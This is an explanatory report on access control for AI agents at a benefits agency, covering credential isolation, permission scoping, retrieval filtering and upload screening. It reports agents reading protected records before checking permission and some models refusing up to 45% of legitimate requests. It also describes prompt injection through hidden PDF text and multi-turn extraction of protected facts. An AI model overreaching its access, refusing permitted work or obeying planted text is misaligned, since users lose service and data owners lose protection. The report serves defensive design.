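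*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform of the same name. When a user sends a message, the platform starts a copy of the agent for that user and conversation. The agent runs in one container, an isolated space with its own files and processes, and each set of tools runs in a separate container. The platform puts a secret only into the container that needs it, and never into the one running the agent. The agent sends a request to the tool's container, which uses the secret to carry it out and returns only the result.

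Each copy of the agent also receives its own certificate at start-up. The platform checks that certificate at the start of every connection to its services, and the agent can reach only the services that a policy explicitly allows. After five minutes of inactivity (the default limit), Agyn shuts the agent down and deletes its network identity.

Benkovich and Valkov conclude that even a compromised model cannot leak credentials or reach unauthorized services. They work for the company that makes Agyn and report no security tests. The design gives good reason to believe the claim about credentials, because a model cannot disclose what never enters its context. But the model can still misuse a credential it never sees, because the tool's container will carry out any request it accepts. An assistant on Agyn that could ask for any case file would be as dangerous as one without it, so the platform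 complements the intersection rule but cannot replace it.

Agyn also saves the agent's files and conversation when it shuts the agent down, and reattaches them when the user returns. A new copy of the agent, with a new certificate, may therefore start by reading the same planted text that misled the old one.

### Can software work out what a task needs?

A case number determines much of the access the benefits assistant needs, but many office requests do not include one. For example, a manager might ask an agent to find out why a supplier's invoice is late. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested whether a small model could predict from such a request which permissions the agent would need.

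Noyan, an independent researcher, used 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the minimum set of permissions it needs, out of 15, such as reading a database or sending external email. The riskiest permissions count for three points, the middle group for two and the safest for one. The paper calls the total for an agent's permissions its severity-weighted exposure, which is 31 points for an agent that holds all 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100.

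The system had three layers. Role limits capped the permissions each department's agents could ever hold. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, then read the task and picked the permissions it seemed to need, with a higher threshold for riskier ones. Finally, three fixed rules removed dangerous combinations, such as database and open internet access, unless company policy gave the department a reason for the combination.

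Compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions, role limits alone removed 27.9% of the exposure, and role limits combined with the classifier removed 84.4%. Few careful organisations would give every agent all 15, so role limits alone are a fairer baseline. Measured against that baseline, adding the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

These percentages also count permissions the task needed and did not get, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. A perfect system would score at most about 86% on Noyan's figures, because the tasks need some permissions. The classifier came close to that ceiling partly by refusing permissions that tasks needed. It refused at least one on 21% of test tasks, or 23% with the role limits added. Before running the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for real use that included keeping this rate below 10%, and no setting met the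 standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one on 42%, while the small classifier granted an unnecessary one on 23%.

Permissions that are too strict can weaken human review. When the system withholds a permission, the task fails or the agent asks a person for more access. At a rate of one task in five, a caseworker who gave the assistant 50 jobs a day would see about ten such requests. NIST warns that people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. It compares the effect to an attack in which criminals send repeated login prompts until the victim taps "allow".

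The fixed rules removed nothing while the classifier was working, because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination of permissions. Noyan then tested the rules as a backstop, with the classifier not working. They cut the role limits of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Almost all the blocked tasks would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. The rules should have restricted what the agent did, rather than which permissions it held at the start. Noyan proposes blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it, but has not tested this.

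Noyan compares the classifier with Conseca, a 2025 system by Tsai and Bagdasarian that decides later, generating a policy each time the agent attempts an action. Conseca can in principle take account of what the agent has learned so far, for instance that a doctor's letter mentions an earlier report. Noyan's classifier fixes the permissions before the agent has read anything, so a document it reads later cannot cause the system to grant more. For an assistant that reads uploads from strangers, deciding early looks safer, though more tasks will stall. Noyan does not test the two systems side by side.

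The early decision relies on the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker can influence that description. All 600 tasks were harmless, so the experiment does not measure how often this would happen. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it may perform worse in a new one.

A more basic limit for the benefits agency is that the permissions in Noyan's experiment cover kinds of action, such as reading a database, without specifying which record. An agent that checks a payslip and writes to the claimant needs permission to read case files and send letters. Even a perfect classifier would grant both, so the hidden line in the PDF would still work. A third of the errors, by weight, came from the single permission to read databases, which led Noyan to a similar conclusion and a recommendation of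 finer permissions over a better classifier.

### Should a language model make the decision?

In Noyan's design, a model can only narrow what the role limits already allow. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) gives language models much more authority by making them the policy decision point.

Their system divides the decision among several agents, all running on the same Llama 3.1 model with different instructions. Each agent retrieves relevant policies from its own store and reads the request. Core agents check identity, certificates and known threats, and a refusal from any of them ends the matter. If they all approve, supporting agents look at things like the condition of the device and the rules for the data. Each agent *i* returns a trust score *s*ᵢ and a confidence *c*ᵢ, both between 0 and 1, and the system combines them:

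T = Σ *c*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ

T is an average that gives more weight to confident agents. The request succeeds if T reaches the threshold for that part of the network. In one example, the threshold for a classified network was 0.85.

Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 invented requests from a simulated military coalition, half of which it should have allowed. It got 95% right, and three of its eight errors allowed requests it should have refused. They also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules, which got all 160 right. The rules took less than a millisecond per decision, while the agents took between 45 and 134 seconds in the timed examples. At 45 seconds each, the checks on an assistant that made 20 tool calls would take 15 minutes. The tests ran without a graphics processor, and better hardware would shorten the wait considerably but would not correct the errors.

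Roy and colleagues still see five reasons to use models. Nobody has to write a rule for every case, and the system can decide without a person, explain its decisions in plain language, respond to threats that no rule anticipated, and apply a new policy as soon as someone adds it to the store. They consider fixed rules too rigid for a battlefield, where devices move and missions change by the hour.

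The point about unanticipated threats is the most important of these, but the experiment could not test it. The fixed rules decided all 160 requests correctly, so none required judgment beyond the written policies. The argument about speed of change is weaker than it seems, because many rule engines also read their policies from a store that administrators can update at any time. A model's explanation may help an investigator, but it is also generated text and may not reflect what produced the decision. With a fixed rule, the investigator can find the exact condition that failed and reproduce the result by running the rule again.

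A model that decides on access is itself vulnerable to prompt injection, the weakness it is supposed to guard against. Each agent in Agentic-ZTA reads details of the request as part of its prompt, so an attacker may be able to plant instructions there. Roy and colleagues did not test this. They argue that one compromised agent can block access but cannot grant it alone. This protection is weaker when all the agents share one model, because an instruction that works on one may work on the others.

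On this evidence, the agency should use fixed rules for the final decision wherever it can write its policy down, and it can do so for most of the benefits assistant's work. Models can still help where their mistakes would not widen access. For example, a model can suggest a smaller set of permissions for a task, as Noyan's does, or draft a new rule for an administrator to check and test before it takes effect.

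### What NIST asked, and what followed

Much of this remains unsettled, and NIST asked for help with it in February 2026. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, and invited comments until 2 April. Their questions included:

- **Identity:** What information should an agent's identity contain, and should it be fixed or change with each task?
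- **Authentication:** What counts as strong proof of an agent's identity, and how should organisations issue, update and revoke its keys?
- **Least privilege:** How can anyone set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions they cannot fully predict?
- **Delegation:** How should an agent prove that it is acting for someone, and how can it convey what it intends to do?
- **Combined data:** If an agent draws on several sources, how sensitive is the result, and may the user see it?
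- **Records:** How can agents log their actions and intentions so that nobody can tamper with the log, and how can investigators trace an action to the person who authorized it?
- **Prompt injection:** Which controls help prevent it, and which limit the damage afterwards?

The proposed project leaves out some systems that matter to governments. It excludes systems that only retrieve documents and answer from them, though an agency might well start with one. Its first phase also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, such as a claimant's own agent.

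The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a talk on them, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST planned to use such comments in drafting a project description, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The August post was the first in a series based partly on the comments, and the second, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed in October. The notice for Galluzzo's 10 November talk still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST intends to end with a practice guide based on working examples built in its laboratories.

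The August post is fairly firm that agents should have their own identities, tied to whoever operates them, and that credentials should last no longer than the agent needs them. For delegation, it points to standards that already work for simple cases and to others still in development. It advises organisations to scope permissions tightly but does not explain how to do so for an agent whose next step nobody can predict. It also leaves open how to judge the sensitivity of combined data.

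In August, Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said that the government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A benefits assistant that needs a tax record would therefore have to prove its identity to another department that may use a different system, and the quickest workaround is to give the assistant a shared password.

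## How is harmful or illegal content stopped at upload?

A token limited to one case number controls which records the benefits assistant can open, but not what people upload to it. A claimant's evidence may contain malware or an illegal image, and a caseworker may attach a document that the AI service is not approved to hold. The agency needs to catch these files before they reach the model, because after that, copies spread to logs and saved conversations.

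Suppose a welfare adviser emails the caseworker a zip archive with a claimant's payslips as PDFs, a spreadsheet of earnings and some photographs. The caseworker wants the assistant to summarise it all, so she uploads the archive from her laptop to the assistant.

### From the laptop to the model

The gateway in front of the assistant first applies an ordinary zero-trust check, allowing the upload only if the caseworker has logged in, the agency manages her laptop, and the agency has approved this AI service for claimants' data. A filter on the laptop or network blocks uploads to other AI services.

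Data loss prevention software then checks how sensitive the files are by comparing their content with rules about which data may go where. It can look for a label such as "Secret", words that tend to appear in classified papers, or patterns such as the format of a bank account number. At a benefits agency, the rules have to depend on the destination, because nearly every file contains personal data and blocking all of it would stop the work. The check also depends on good labels. Officials at a 2026 roundtable said US agencies still have gaps in how they classify and tag data, according to *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems*, an account from ATARC, a non-profit that brings federal technology staff together.

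The archive is next checked for dangerous files. *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual and written by its signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, sets rules for files that move between networks. Several are mandatory for classified networks but only recommended elsewhere. An agency should list the file types its work requires and block the rest. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Data transfer and upload protection* adds that the filter should identify a file's type by inspecting the file rather than relying on its extension, since anyone can rename a program "payslip.pdf".

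GCSB also wants the filter to unpack archives and test every file inside. The filter needs a limit on the memory and disk space this takes, because attackers build small archives that expand until the machine runs out of either. The filter should block any file it cannot inspect, such as a PDF locked with an unknown password.

Antivirus software mostly recognises malware by its resemblance to known samples, so GCSB recommends scanning with several different products. New malware may still get past all of them, but converting the file to a simpler format can remove some of what they miss. The agency can convert a PDF to plain text, a spreadsheet to a bare table of values, or a slide deck to a series of pictures. Conversion keeps the information but usually removes scripts and other active content, whether or not a scanner would have flagged them. If staff need the original format, the agency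 can instead sanitise the file by removing scripts and hidden details, though GCSB considers this less secure.

Conversion strips the formulas from the spreadsheet. It also makes the digital signature on a doctor's letter unverifiable, so the agency has to check signatures before it converts anything. Conversion is a poor defence against prompt injection because the white text in the claimant's PDF survives as plain text, where it looks like every other line. The agency could remove the invisible line by turning each page into an image and extracting the text with OCR, but an attacker can also write instructions in visible print.

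A file that fails a check goes into quarantine, a store that neither the caseworker nor the assistant can open. Under GCSB's rules, it stays there until a trusted person other than the originator reviews and approves it, so the caseworker cannot release her own upload. Most quarantined files need only a routine decision, such as releasing a payslip that a scanner misjudged. A suspected child abuse image needs a separate process, because only certain officials may lawfully hold it and the law may require that it be reported.

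### Matching images against a list

The photographs in the archive go through one more check, which compares them with lists of known child sexual abuse material. The agency needs only the hashes of the illegal images for this, not copies of them. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file, and nobody can recreate an image from its hash.

An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, identifies one file. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different one. Exact matching is fast and its matches are almost never wrong, but anyone can defeat it by resaving the image at slightly lower quality.

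A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like. The software shrinks the image, discards the colour and fine detail, and records the remaining pattern of light and dark as a string of ones and zeros. Similar pictures get similar strings. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ and declares a match if the count is below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also wrongly matches more harmless pictures.

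*PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) tested PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook had released for others to use. It was nearly perfect on images resized or converted to another format, but much weaker on rotated or cropped ones. Storing extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions helped, but using them effectively would have required a substantial change to the threshold. Microsoft says that a 2023 update to PhotoDNA, the most widely used system, finds more flipped and rotated images, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) on how email and messaging companies look for abuse material.

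The Commission puts PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than one in 50 billion, an estimate from congressional testimony in 2019. This rate is the share of innocent images that the tool flags. Google's figures from actual use instead measure the share of flagged items that turn out to be innocent. In 2024, human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that Google's hash matching had flagged, or 0.54%, down from 1.14% the year before. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a tool can do very well on one and badly on the other.

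Neither kind of hash reliably finds new material, because a match requires someone to have already found the image, confirmed what it shows and added it to a list. New photographs and newly generated AI images are not yet on any list. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material, says it received more than 7,000 reports in 2025 of users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material. A perceptual hash may still catch a generated image that closely resembles a listed one, but it will miss a wholly new image.

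### Classifiers for new material

Companies try to fill this gap with classifiers. Developers train a classifier on images or text that people have labelled, and it gives each new item a score for how likely it is to be prohibited. The operator chooses the score at which the classifier flags an item. As with perceptual hashes, a more sensitive setting misses less prohibited content but flags more innocent files.

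Published error rates vary widely:

- **New abuse images:** Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, said in 2021 that its classifier could run at 99% precision, meaning that 99% of its alarms are right, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The European Commission repeats both figures.
- **New images and grooming:** Moderators at Yubo, a social app, took no action on 20% of the cases its tools flagged in 2023 and 13% in 2024.
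- **Any picture of a child:** *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested tools that find all images of children, so that developers can remove them from the training data of image generators. The best method that used both picture and caption found 93.9% of them but also flagged 35.0% of the other images.
- **Harmful text:** *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial filter on messages about fraud, bullying and similar harms. In English, it caught 88.6% of the harmful cases and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the harmless ones. The false positive rate on Ukrainian text was 4.3%, though the test was too small to be sure of the difference.

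Thorn's two figures can both be true only if at least 9% of the files are abuse material. Below that proportion, even a classifier that found every abuse file would raise too many false alarms for 99% of its alarms to be right. That proportion is plausible in a test set or on a seized hard drive, but not in the mail a benefits agency receives.

The text filter's results also depended on which AI model wrote the test cases. The filter caught 93.6% of the harmful cases written by Claude but only 19 of 28 written by Qwen, a Chinese model. It did worse on subtle messages than on blunt ones, and worse on conversations than on single messages. An agency has to test a filter on its own letters and forms to know how it will perform on them.

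Much less is known about what classifiers miss in actual use. The error rates that companies gave the Commission cover only false alarms, which reviewers can count because they see each one. Counting the misses would require checking a large sample of files that no tool had flagged.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose people upload one million files, and 100 of them are prohibited. A detector catches 99% of the prohibited files and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

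- true alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- share of alarms that are right: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Ten out of every eleven alarms are false, although the detector wrongly flags only one innocent file in a thousand. This happens because innocent files outnumber prohibited ones by about 10,000 to one. The proportion of prohibited files, called the base rate, affects the share of alarms that are false as much as the quality of the detector does.

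Real base rates can be lower still. According to the European Commission, Microsoft identified abuse material in 0.00027% of the items it scanned in both 2023 and 2024, or fewer than three per million. The true proportion may be somewhat higher, because Microsoft could count only what its tools found. The table applies different rates to one million uploads.

| Detector and uploads | Prohibited files | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
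|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Same detector, Microsoft's base rate | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Text filter with *SITO*'s English error rates | 100 | 89 | 13,000 | 0.7% |
| Example detector with false positives cut to 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 10 | 91% |

An agency that automatically rejected every flagged file would turn away about 1,000 innocent people's evidence to stop 99 prohibited files. If it also reported each alarm to the police, it would accuse those people of a serious crime. Human review is practical at this scale, because 1,100 alarms at two minutes each take about 37 hours, or one person's working week. The text filter in the table would need more than 400 hours of review, and reviewers would have to stay alert through roughly 150 false alarms for each real one.

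Amazon had this problem on a much larger scale. In 2025, it scanned billions of images and videos from the public web before using them to train its AI models. The scan flagged 1,098,047 as possible abuse material, and Amazon removed and reported them all. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376, so 99.60% of the flags were false, according to Amazon's (2026) reply to Senator Charles Grassley's questions about the reports. Even so, Amazon wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of what it scanned.

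These alarms came from hash matching, which is usually the accurate method. Amazon deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, a spokesperson said in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). That made sense for cleaning training data, where losing a million innocent pictures out of billions hardly matters, but it was a poor setting for reports to investigators. Amazon submitted 1.1 million of the 1.5 million AI-related reports that NCMEC counted in 2025, and its reports contained no information NCMEC could act on. Amazon withdrew the false ones and supplied web addresses, where it had them, for the rest. On Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, human reviewers verify each match.

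The benefits agency can likewise use different thresholds for different consequences. A weak match is enough to withhold a photograph from the assistant until someone has looked at it, because this causes only a short delay. The agency should not refuse the evidence, suspend the claim or name the claimant in a report until a trained person has confirmed the match. It also has to process the rest of the claim in the meantime, so that the delay doesn't penalize people whose photographs the detector wrongly flagged.

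A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that its customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. The software matched about 1.46 million of them to known material and classified another 3.8 million as suspected new material. If the classifier had checked every file at a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would have raised about 415 million false alarms. Customers must therefore have used a much stricter setting, run the classifier on only some of the files, or both. It is impossible to tell from these totals how much new material went undetected as a result.

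### Spillage and the CISA uploads

Malware scanners and lists of known illegal images do little to stop spillage, the transfer of sensitive data to a system not authorized to hold it. To prevent it, the agency has to check how the data is labeled and where it is being sent. A much-discussed recent case of spillage involved the official in charge of defending US civilian government networks.

Madhu Gottumukkala became acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in May 2025. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff. Soon after arriving, he asked for special permission to use it. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that he had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None was classified, but they were marked "for official use only". TechRepublic's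 *Trump’s Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the account to four department officials.

CISA confirmed that Gottumukkala had an exception. Its spokeswoman said that he "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was short-term and limited, according to Hansen in *CISA confirms acting director used ChatGPT under short term exception*. The description of the documents still rests on the unnamed officials. CISA also disputed the dates, saying he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, but the officials said the uploads set off several alerts in the first week of August. If both are right, the alerts came about two weeks or more after the uploads.

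The default block kept most staff off ChatGPT, security sensors detected Gottumukkala's uploads, and the alerts led senior officials to review what he had sent. But his exception exempted him from the block, and nothing else stopped him from uploading the documents. A rule against uploading files marked "for official use only" is among the easiest to write. It is unclear whether the "DHS controls" included such a rule and it failed, or whether the exception disabled it too. An exception should cover as little as possible. The department could have let him use ChatGPT and still blocked marked documents.

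The outcome of the review is also unclear. Department policy calls for investigating the cause and effect of such an exposure and deciding on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. Starks (2026) reported in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* that CISA had a different acting director, Nick Andersen, by November 2026.

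### Cleaning up after a spill

Disciplining someone for uploading files does not remove the files. In a February letter, Grassley (2026) asked CISA to list every file Gottumukkala had uploaded and to say whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing them.

When a document spills onto an agency's own network, security staff find out who received it and isolate the affected machines. They then delete every copy, including those in mailboxes and backups, and check whether anyone forwarded it. For classified material, they may have to wipe or destroy the drives. This is slow work, but the agency controls the machines and knows what text to search for. With an AI service, copies may sit on a supplier's servers, where the agency has less control, and the text may have changed form, which makes it harder to search for.

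- **Prompts and conversations:** Deleting a conversation removes it from the user's screen. The supplier may keep a copy for a time for security or legal reasons, so the agency has to ask for its deletion and rely on the supplier's word.
- **Logs:** The agency's monitoring software may have recorded the prompt, and its data loss prevention tool may have saved the file as evidence. Staff have to remove the sensitive text without destroying the record of who sent it and when.
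- **Memory:** Some agents save notes for later sessions. A note may summarise the document in other words, so a search for the original text will not find it. A platform such as Agyn, which saves each conversation for the agent's next copy, would also pass on the spilled text.
- **Retrieval stores:** A retrieval system usually splits documents into passages and stores a numerical version of each for searching. Deleting the original leaves these behind unless the system has recorded which document each passage came from.
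- **Training data:** Deleting a document from a training set is simple before training starts. Training on it makes small changes to a very large number of the model's internal values, and nobody can pick out the ones that hold that document.

If a model has been trained on a spilled document, the sure remedy is to return to a version from before the spill or to retrain the model without the document. Both are expensive, and a customer has little power to demand either from the maker of a public chatbot. Researchers have developed methods for making a model "unlearn" material, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone. The practical risk from a single upload may be small, because a model is unlikely to repeat a document word for word after being trained on it once, but an agency responsible for a secret still cannot treat that risk as zero.

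Agencies do best to agree on data-handling terms in the contract before anyone uploads a file. The contract can forbid training on the agency's data, set a short limit on how long the supplier keeps prompts, and require proof of deletion. Public chatbots offer agencies few of these protections. According to TechRepublic, OpenAI may use what people upload to the public version of ChatGPT to improve its responses to others, whereas the Department of Homeland Security's own chatbot, DHSChat, keeps what staff enter inside federal networks.

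### Does strict blocking push staff to unapproved tools?

Critics of strict blocking argue that it moves risky uploads to places the agency can't see. A caseworker with 40 letters to summarise and no approved tool may photograph them with her own phone and upload them to whichever chatbot she uses at home. The agency then has no contract with the supplier, no log of the upload and no way to clean up afterwards.

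The federal roundtable provides some support for this. Participants said AI tools had become a modern form of "shadow IT", technology that staff use without their organisation's approval. They also described a growing belief among employees that failing to adopt AI could hurt them at work, which pushes them to use tools before they understand the risks. ATARC's account, an anonymous summary of this one discussion, shows that officials worry about unapproved tools. But it gives no figures, so it can't show how many staff use them or whether use is higher in agencies with stricter blocks.

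The CISA case fits the objection only partly, because Gottumukkala asked for an exception instead of evading the block. He used ChatGPT where the department's sensors could detect it, so officials learned what he had uploaded. The same uploads from a personal phone would probably have raised no alarm, which is a good reason to allow some use under supervision. However, the department already had an approved chatbot, and he still wanted the public one. If an approved tool is slower or less capable than what staff have at home, they may use the one at home anyway.

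Blocking uploads still prevents a good deal of harm even if some people evade it. A caseworker who has to photograph 40 letters with her phone, knowing she is breaking a rule, will do it less often than one who can drag in a folder. The largest leaks are also the hardest to carry out by phone, since nobody photographs an entire database of claimants, but a careless employee could upload an export of it in seconds if uploads weren't blocked.

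A block message that explains which rule applied and opens the approved assistant lets the caseworker finish the job. If the message only refuses the upload, she still has the same 40 letters to deal with. GCSB recommends a process for transferring blocked files when staff have a valid reason, with a record of who approved each one. Staff are much more likely to use that process instead of a phone if decisions are quick. Each exception should name the data and the service it covers and expire on a set date, and the sensitivity checks should stay on throughout.

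## How is a model kept from revealing what its user may not see?

Suppose the benefits agency puts case files, staff guidance and fraud investigators' notes into one searchable store, so that the assistant can use them to answer caseworkers' questions. Caseworkers may not see the fraud notes, because a careless remark could warn a suspect, so the developers add a line to the assistant's prompt: "Do not disclose fraud notes to caseworkers." A caseworker then asks if there is anything unusual about claim 4417, and the search puts an investigator's note into the model's context.

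### Why a rule in the prompt is not access control

Access control would have kept the note about the investigation away from the model. The line in the prompt telling the model not to reveal the note only makes disclosure less likely, and a cleverly worded question or a planted instruction can override that line. Even if the model follows the line, replying that it cannot discuss an investigation reveals to the caseworker that there is one.

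Filtering a model's replies gives only limited protection. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and reports a new test of a filter that removed any short run of words matching a protected document. The filter stopped the model from copying long passages, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

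Models also misjudge permissions when nobody is trying to trick them. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave office agents broad access and left them to work out what each requester was entitled to. Each of the 100 tasks had two versions, with company records that made the request permissible in the first and forbidden in the second. An agent passed only if it did the work in the first version and broke no rule in the second. The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of the time. Zhao and Lin chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, so agents would probably do better on ordinary office work.

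In one example, an agent asked to pay an invoice opens the payee's confidential bank record before it has finished checking whether the company has verified the payee. The check fails and the agent correctly refuses to pay, but it has already read the record. Premature reads like this made up 78.3% of the violations, while wrong decisions made on sufficient evidence made up 9.3%. Two Gemini 4 configurations read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden cases. Two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely did so, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

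The best evidence for using instructions in the prompt comes from a second experiment, in which Zhao and Lin told four models which checks to make, but not the results, on 12 tasks involving protected records. Success rates, which had ranged from 31% to 86%, rose to at least 97% for every model. However, an agency that can name the right check for each record can also have ordinary software make it before the model reads the record, and planted text cannot make that software skip the check. Zhao and Lin treat the model's judgment as one layer of defence alongside technical enforcement.

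Using a separate AI system to check permissions does not clearly solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues cite ARBITER, an AI filter for role-based access, which was right on 85% of 389 queries. Its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter.

### Checking permission before the search

The numbers that a retrieval store keeps for each passage represent its meaning. The system converts a question into numbers in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest. Permission-aware retrieval adds checks around that search:

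1. When a document enters the store, software copies its label and its list of permitted readers onto every passage.
2. Each search carries the caseworker's identity and the case number, taken from the same kind of token that the assistant uses for tool calls.
3. The store excludes every passage that she may not read or that the task does not need, and ranks only the rest.
4. Software checks the chosen passages against current permissions just before they enter the context. It checks the reply's sources again before she sees it, in case someone has withdrawn her access in the meantime.

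With these checks, the fraud note never reaches the model, so the model answers as if the note did not exist.

The program that builds the store can undo all this. It has to read every document, so administrators give it an account that can open everything. The store then holds a second copy of the agency's files, which has no permissions unless the program copies those too. Without them, the assistant would quote the fraud note to the caseworker even though she could not open it in the original file system. *Securing the Agent* (2026) reports a test with deliberately similar documents from different customers, in which a search without permission checks leaked data on 52% of queries.

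The permissions also have to come from the system that owns the records. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) warns that a correct permission engine gives no protection if someone sets the labels in a connector's settings instead. If an administrator marks a shared drive "all staff" while connecting it, every later check will let any employee see a fraud note saved there. Copied permissions go out of date, so when an investigator leaves a case, the store has to update every passage from that case's files.

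Some developers search everything first and remove the forbidden passages afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the easiest method to build and the weakest, because only the filter keeps forbidden passages from the model. This method can also miss useful passages that the user may read. If the system fetches the 20 closest passages and 19 belong to cases outside the caseworker's region, she gets only one, even if the store holds many more that are useful and open to her. In *Securing the Agent*, filtering after the search leaked nothing, but the share of relevant passages among the first five results fell from 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000.

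Liu and colleagues cite another study in which late filtering exposed forbidden material in 86.1% of queries. One of the two findings probably counts what the search fetched, and the other what got past the filter. The difference matters if an outside supplier runs the search or logs it, because the supplier then holds the forbidden passages even though the model never reads them.

Filtering inside the database avoids both problems. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) tested this on 50,000 documents, using a database that applies access rules as part of the search. Liu and colleagues report that leakage between customers fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. For its most sensitive files, an agency can go further and keep a separate store for each role, but any passage that several roles share must then be copied into each of their stores.

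Case records need finer checks than documents do. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three questions: whether the user may see this person's record, whether her role covers this kind of data, and which fields the system should hide. The first check has to happen before the assistant lists possible matches. If a caseworker asks about "Mrs Khan" and the assistant offers six women of that name to choose from, she has already learned from the list who claims benefits.

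### Labels that follow the data

Filtering controls what the model reads, but the agency also has to decide who may read what the model writes, such as a summary that a caseworker saves or forwards. Information-flow control does this with rules that follow labels through a computation. The best-known rules come from Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. Sandhu, in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993), states them in roughly this form, where λ means "the label of":

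- **No reading up:** a program *s* may read a file *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*).
- **No writing down:** a program *s* may write to a file *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

The first rule stops a program running at Official level from opening a Secret file. The second stops a program running at Secret level from copying that file into an Official one. Sandhu explains the second rule with a text editor that an uncleared colleague gives to a cleared one. The editor works normally but contains hidden code that copies secret files to where the uncleared colleague can read them. Under the second rule, the copy has to stay Secret, so the uncleared colleague can't read it.

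The second rule applies to programs, not people. An officer cleared for Secret may write an unclassified memo because the organisation trusts the officer to leave the secrets out. A language model counts as a program under this rule, because a planted instruction can subvert it as hidden code can subvert the editor. Strict systems also stop a program from writing to a higher level, because a program at the Official level could otherwise damage Secret files it cannot read.

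A label usually has a level and a set of categories, such as Medical or Fraud. A reader needs at least that level and every category. Denning showed in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) that when a program combines several inputs, the result should carry the least upper bound of their labels, which is the lowest label at least as restrictive as each of them. That label has the highest level among the inputs and all of their categories.

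Suppose an investigator asks the assistant to summarise two documents. One is an intelligence report on a criminal group, labelled Secret with the category Fraud. The other is a claimant's medical letter, labelled Official with the category Medical. Writing ⊕ for "combined with":

(Secret, {Fraud}) ⊕ (Official, {Medical}) = (Secret, {Fraud, Medical})

| Reader's clearance | Intelligence report | Medical letter | Summary |
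|---|---|---|---|
| Official, {Medical} | No | Yes | No |
| Secret, {Fraud} | Yes | No | No |
| Top Secret, {Fraud} | Yes | No | No |
| Secret, {Fraud, Medical} | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reader with Top Secret clearance cannot open the summary because he or she lacks a required category, and a high clearance level does not make up for that. The investigator who asked for the summary also needs both categories. If the investigator lacks either one, the system should never have put the medical letter in the model's context.

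The label depends on everything the model read, including material the summary leaves out, because, as Denning explains, information can flow without anyone copying it. If a program changes a value only when a secret number is zero, anyone who sees the value unchanged learns that the number is not zero. Similarly, if the assistant sends a routine letter only to claimants who are not under investigation, a missing letter reveals that the claimant is under investigation.

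A drawback is that labels only go up. If an assistant reads one Secret paragraph, everything it later writes from the same context is also Secret, even a reminder about a meeting. Over months, a shared memory could rise to the highest level the organization handles. Starting a fresh copy of the assistant for each task limits this, and an authorized reviewer can lower a label before data leaves the system. Labels can also mark text from untrusted sources, which helps protect against instructions planted in it.

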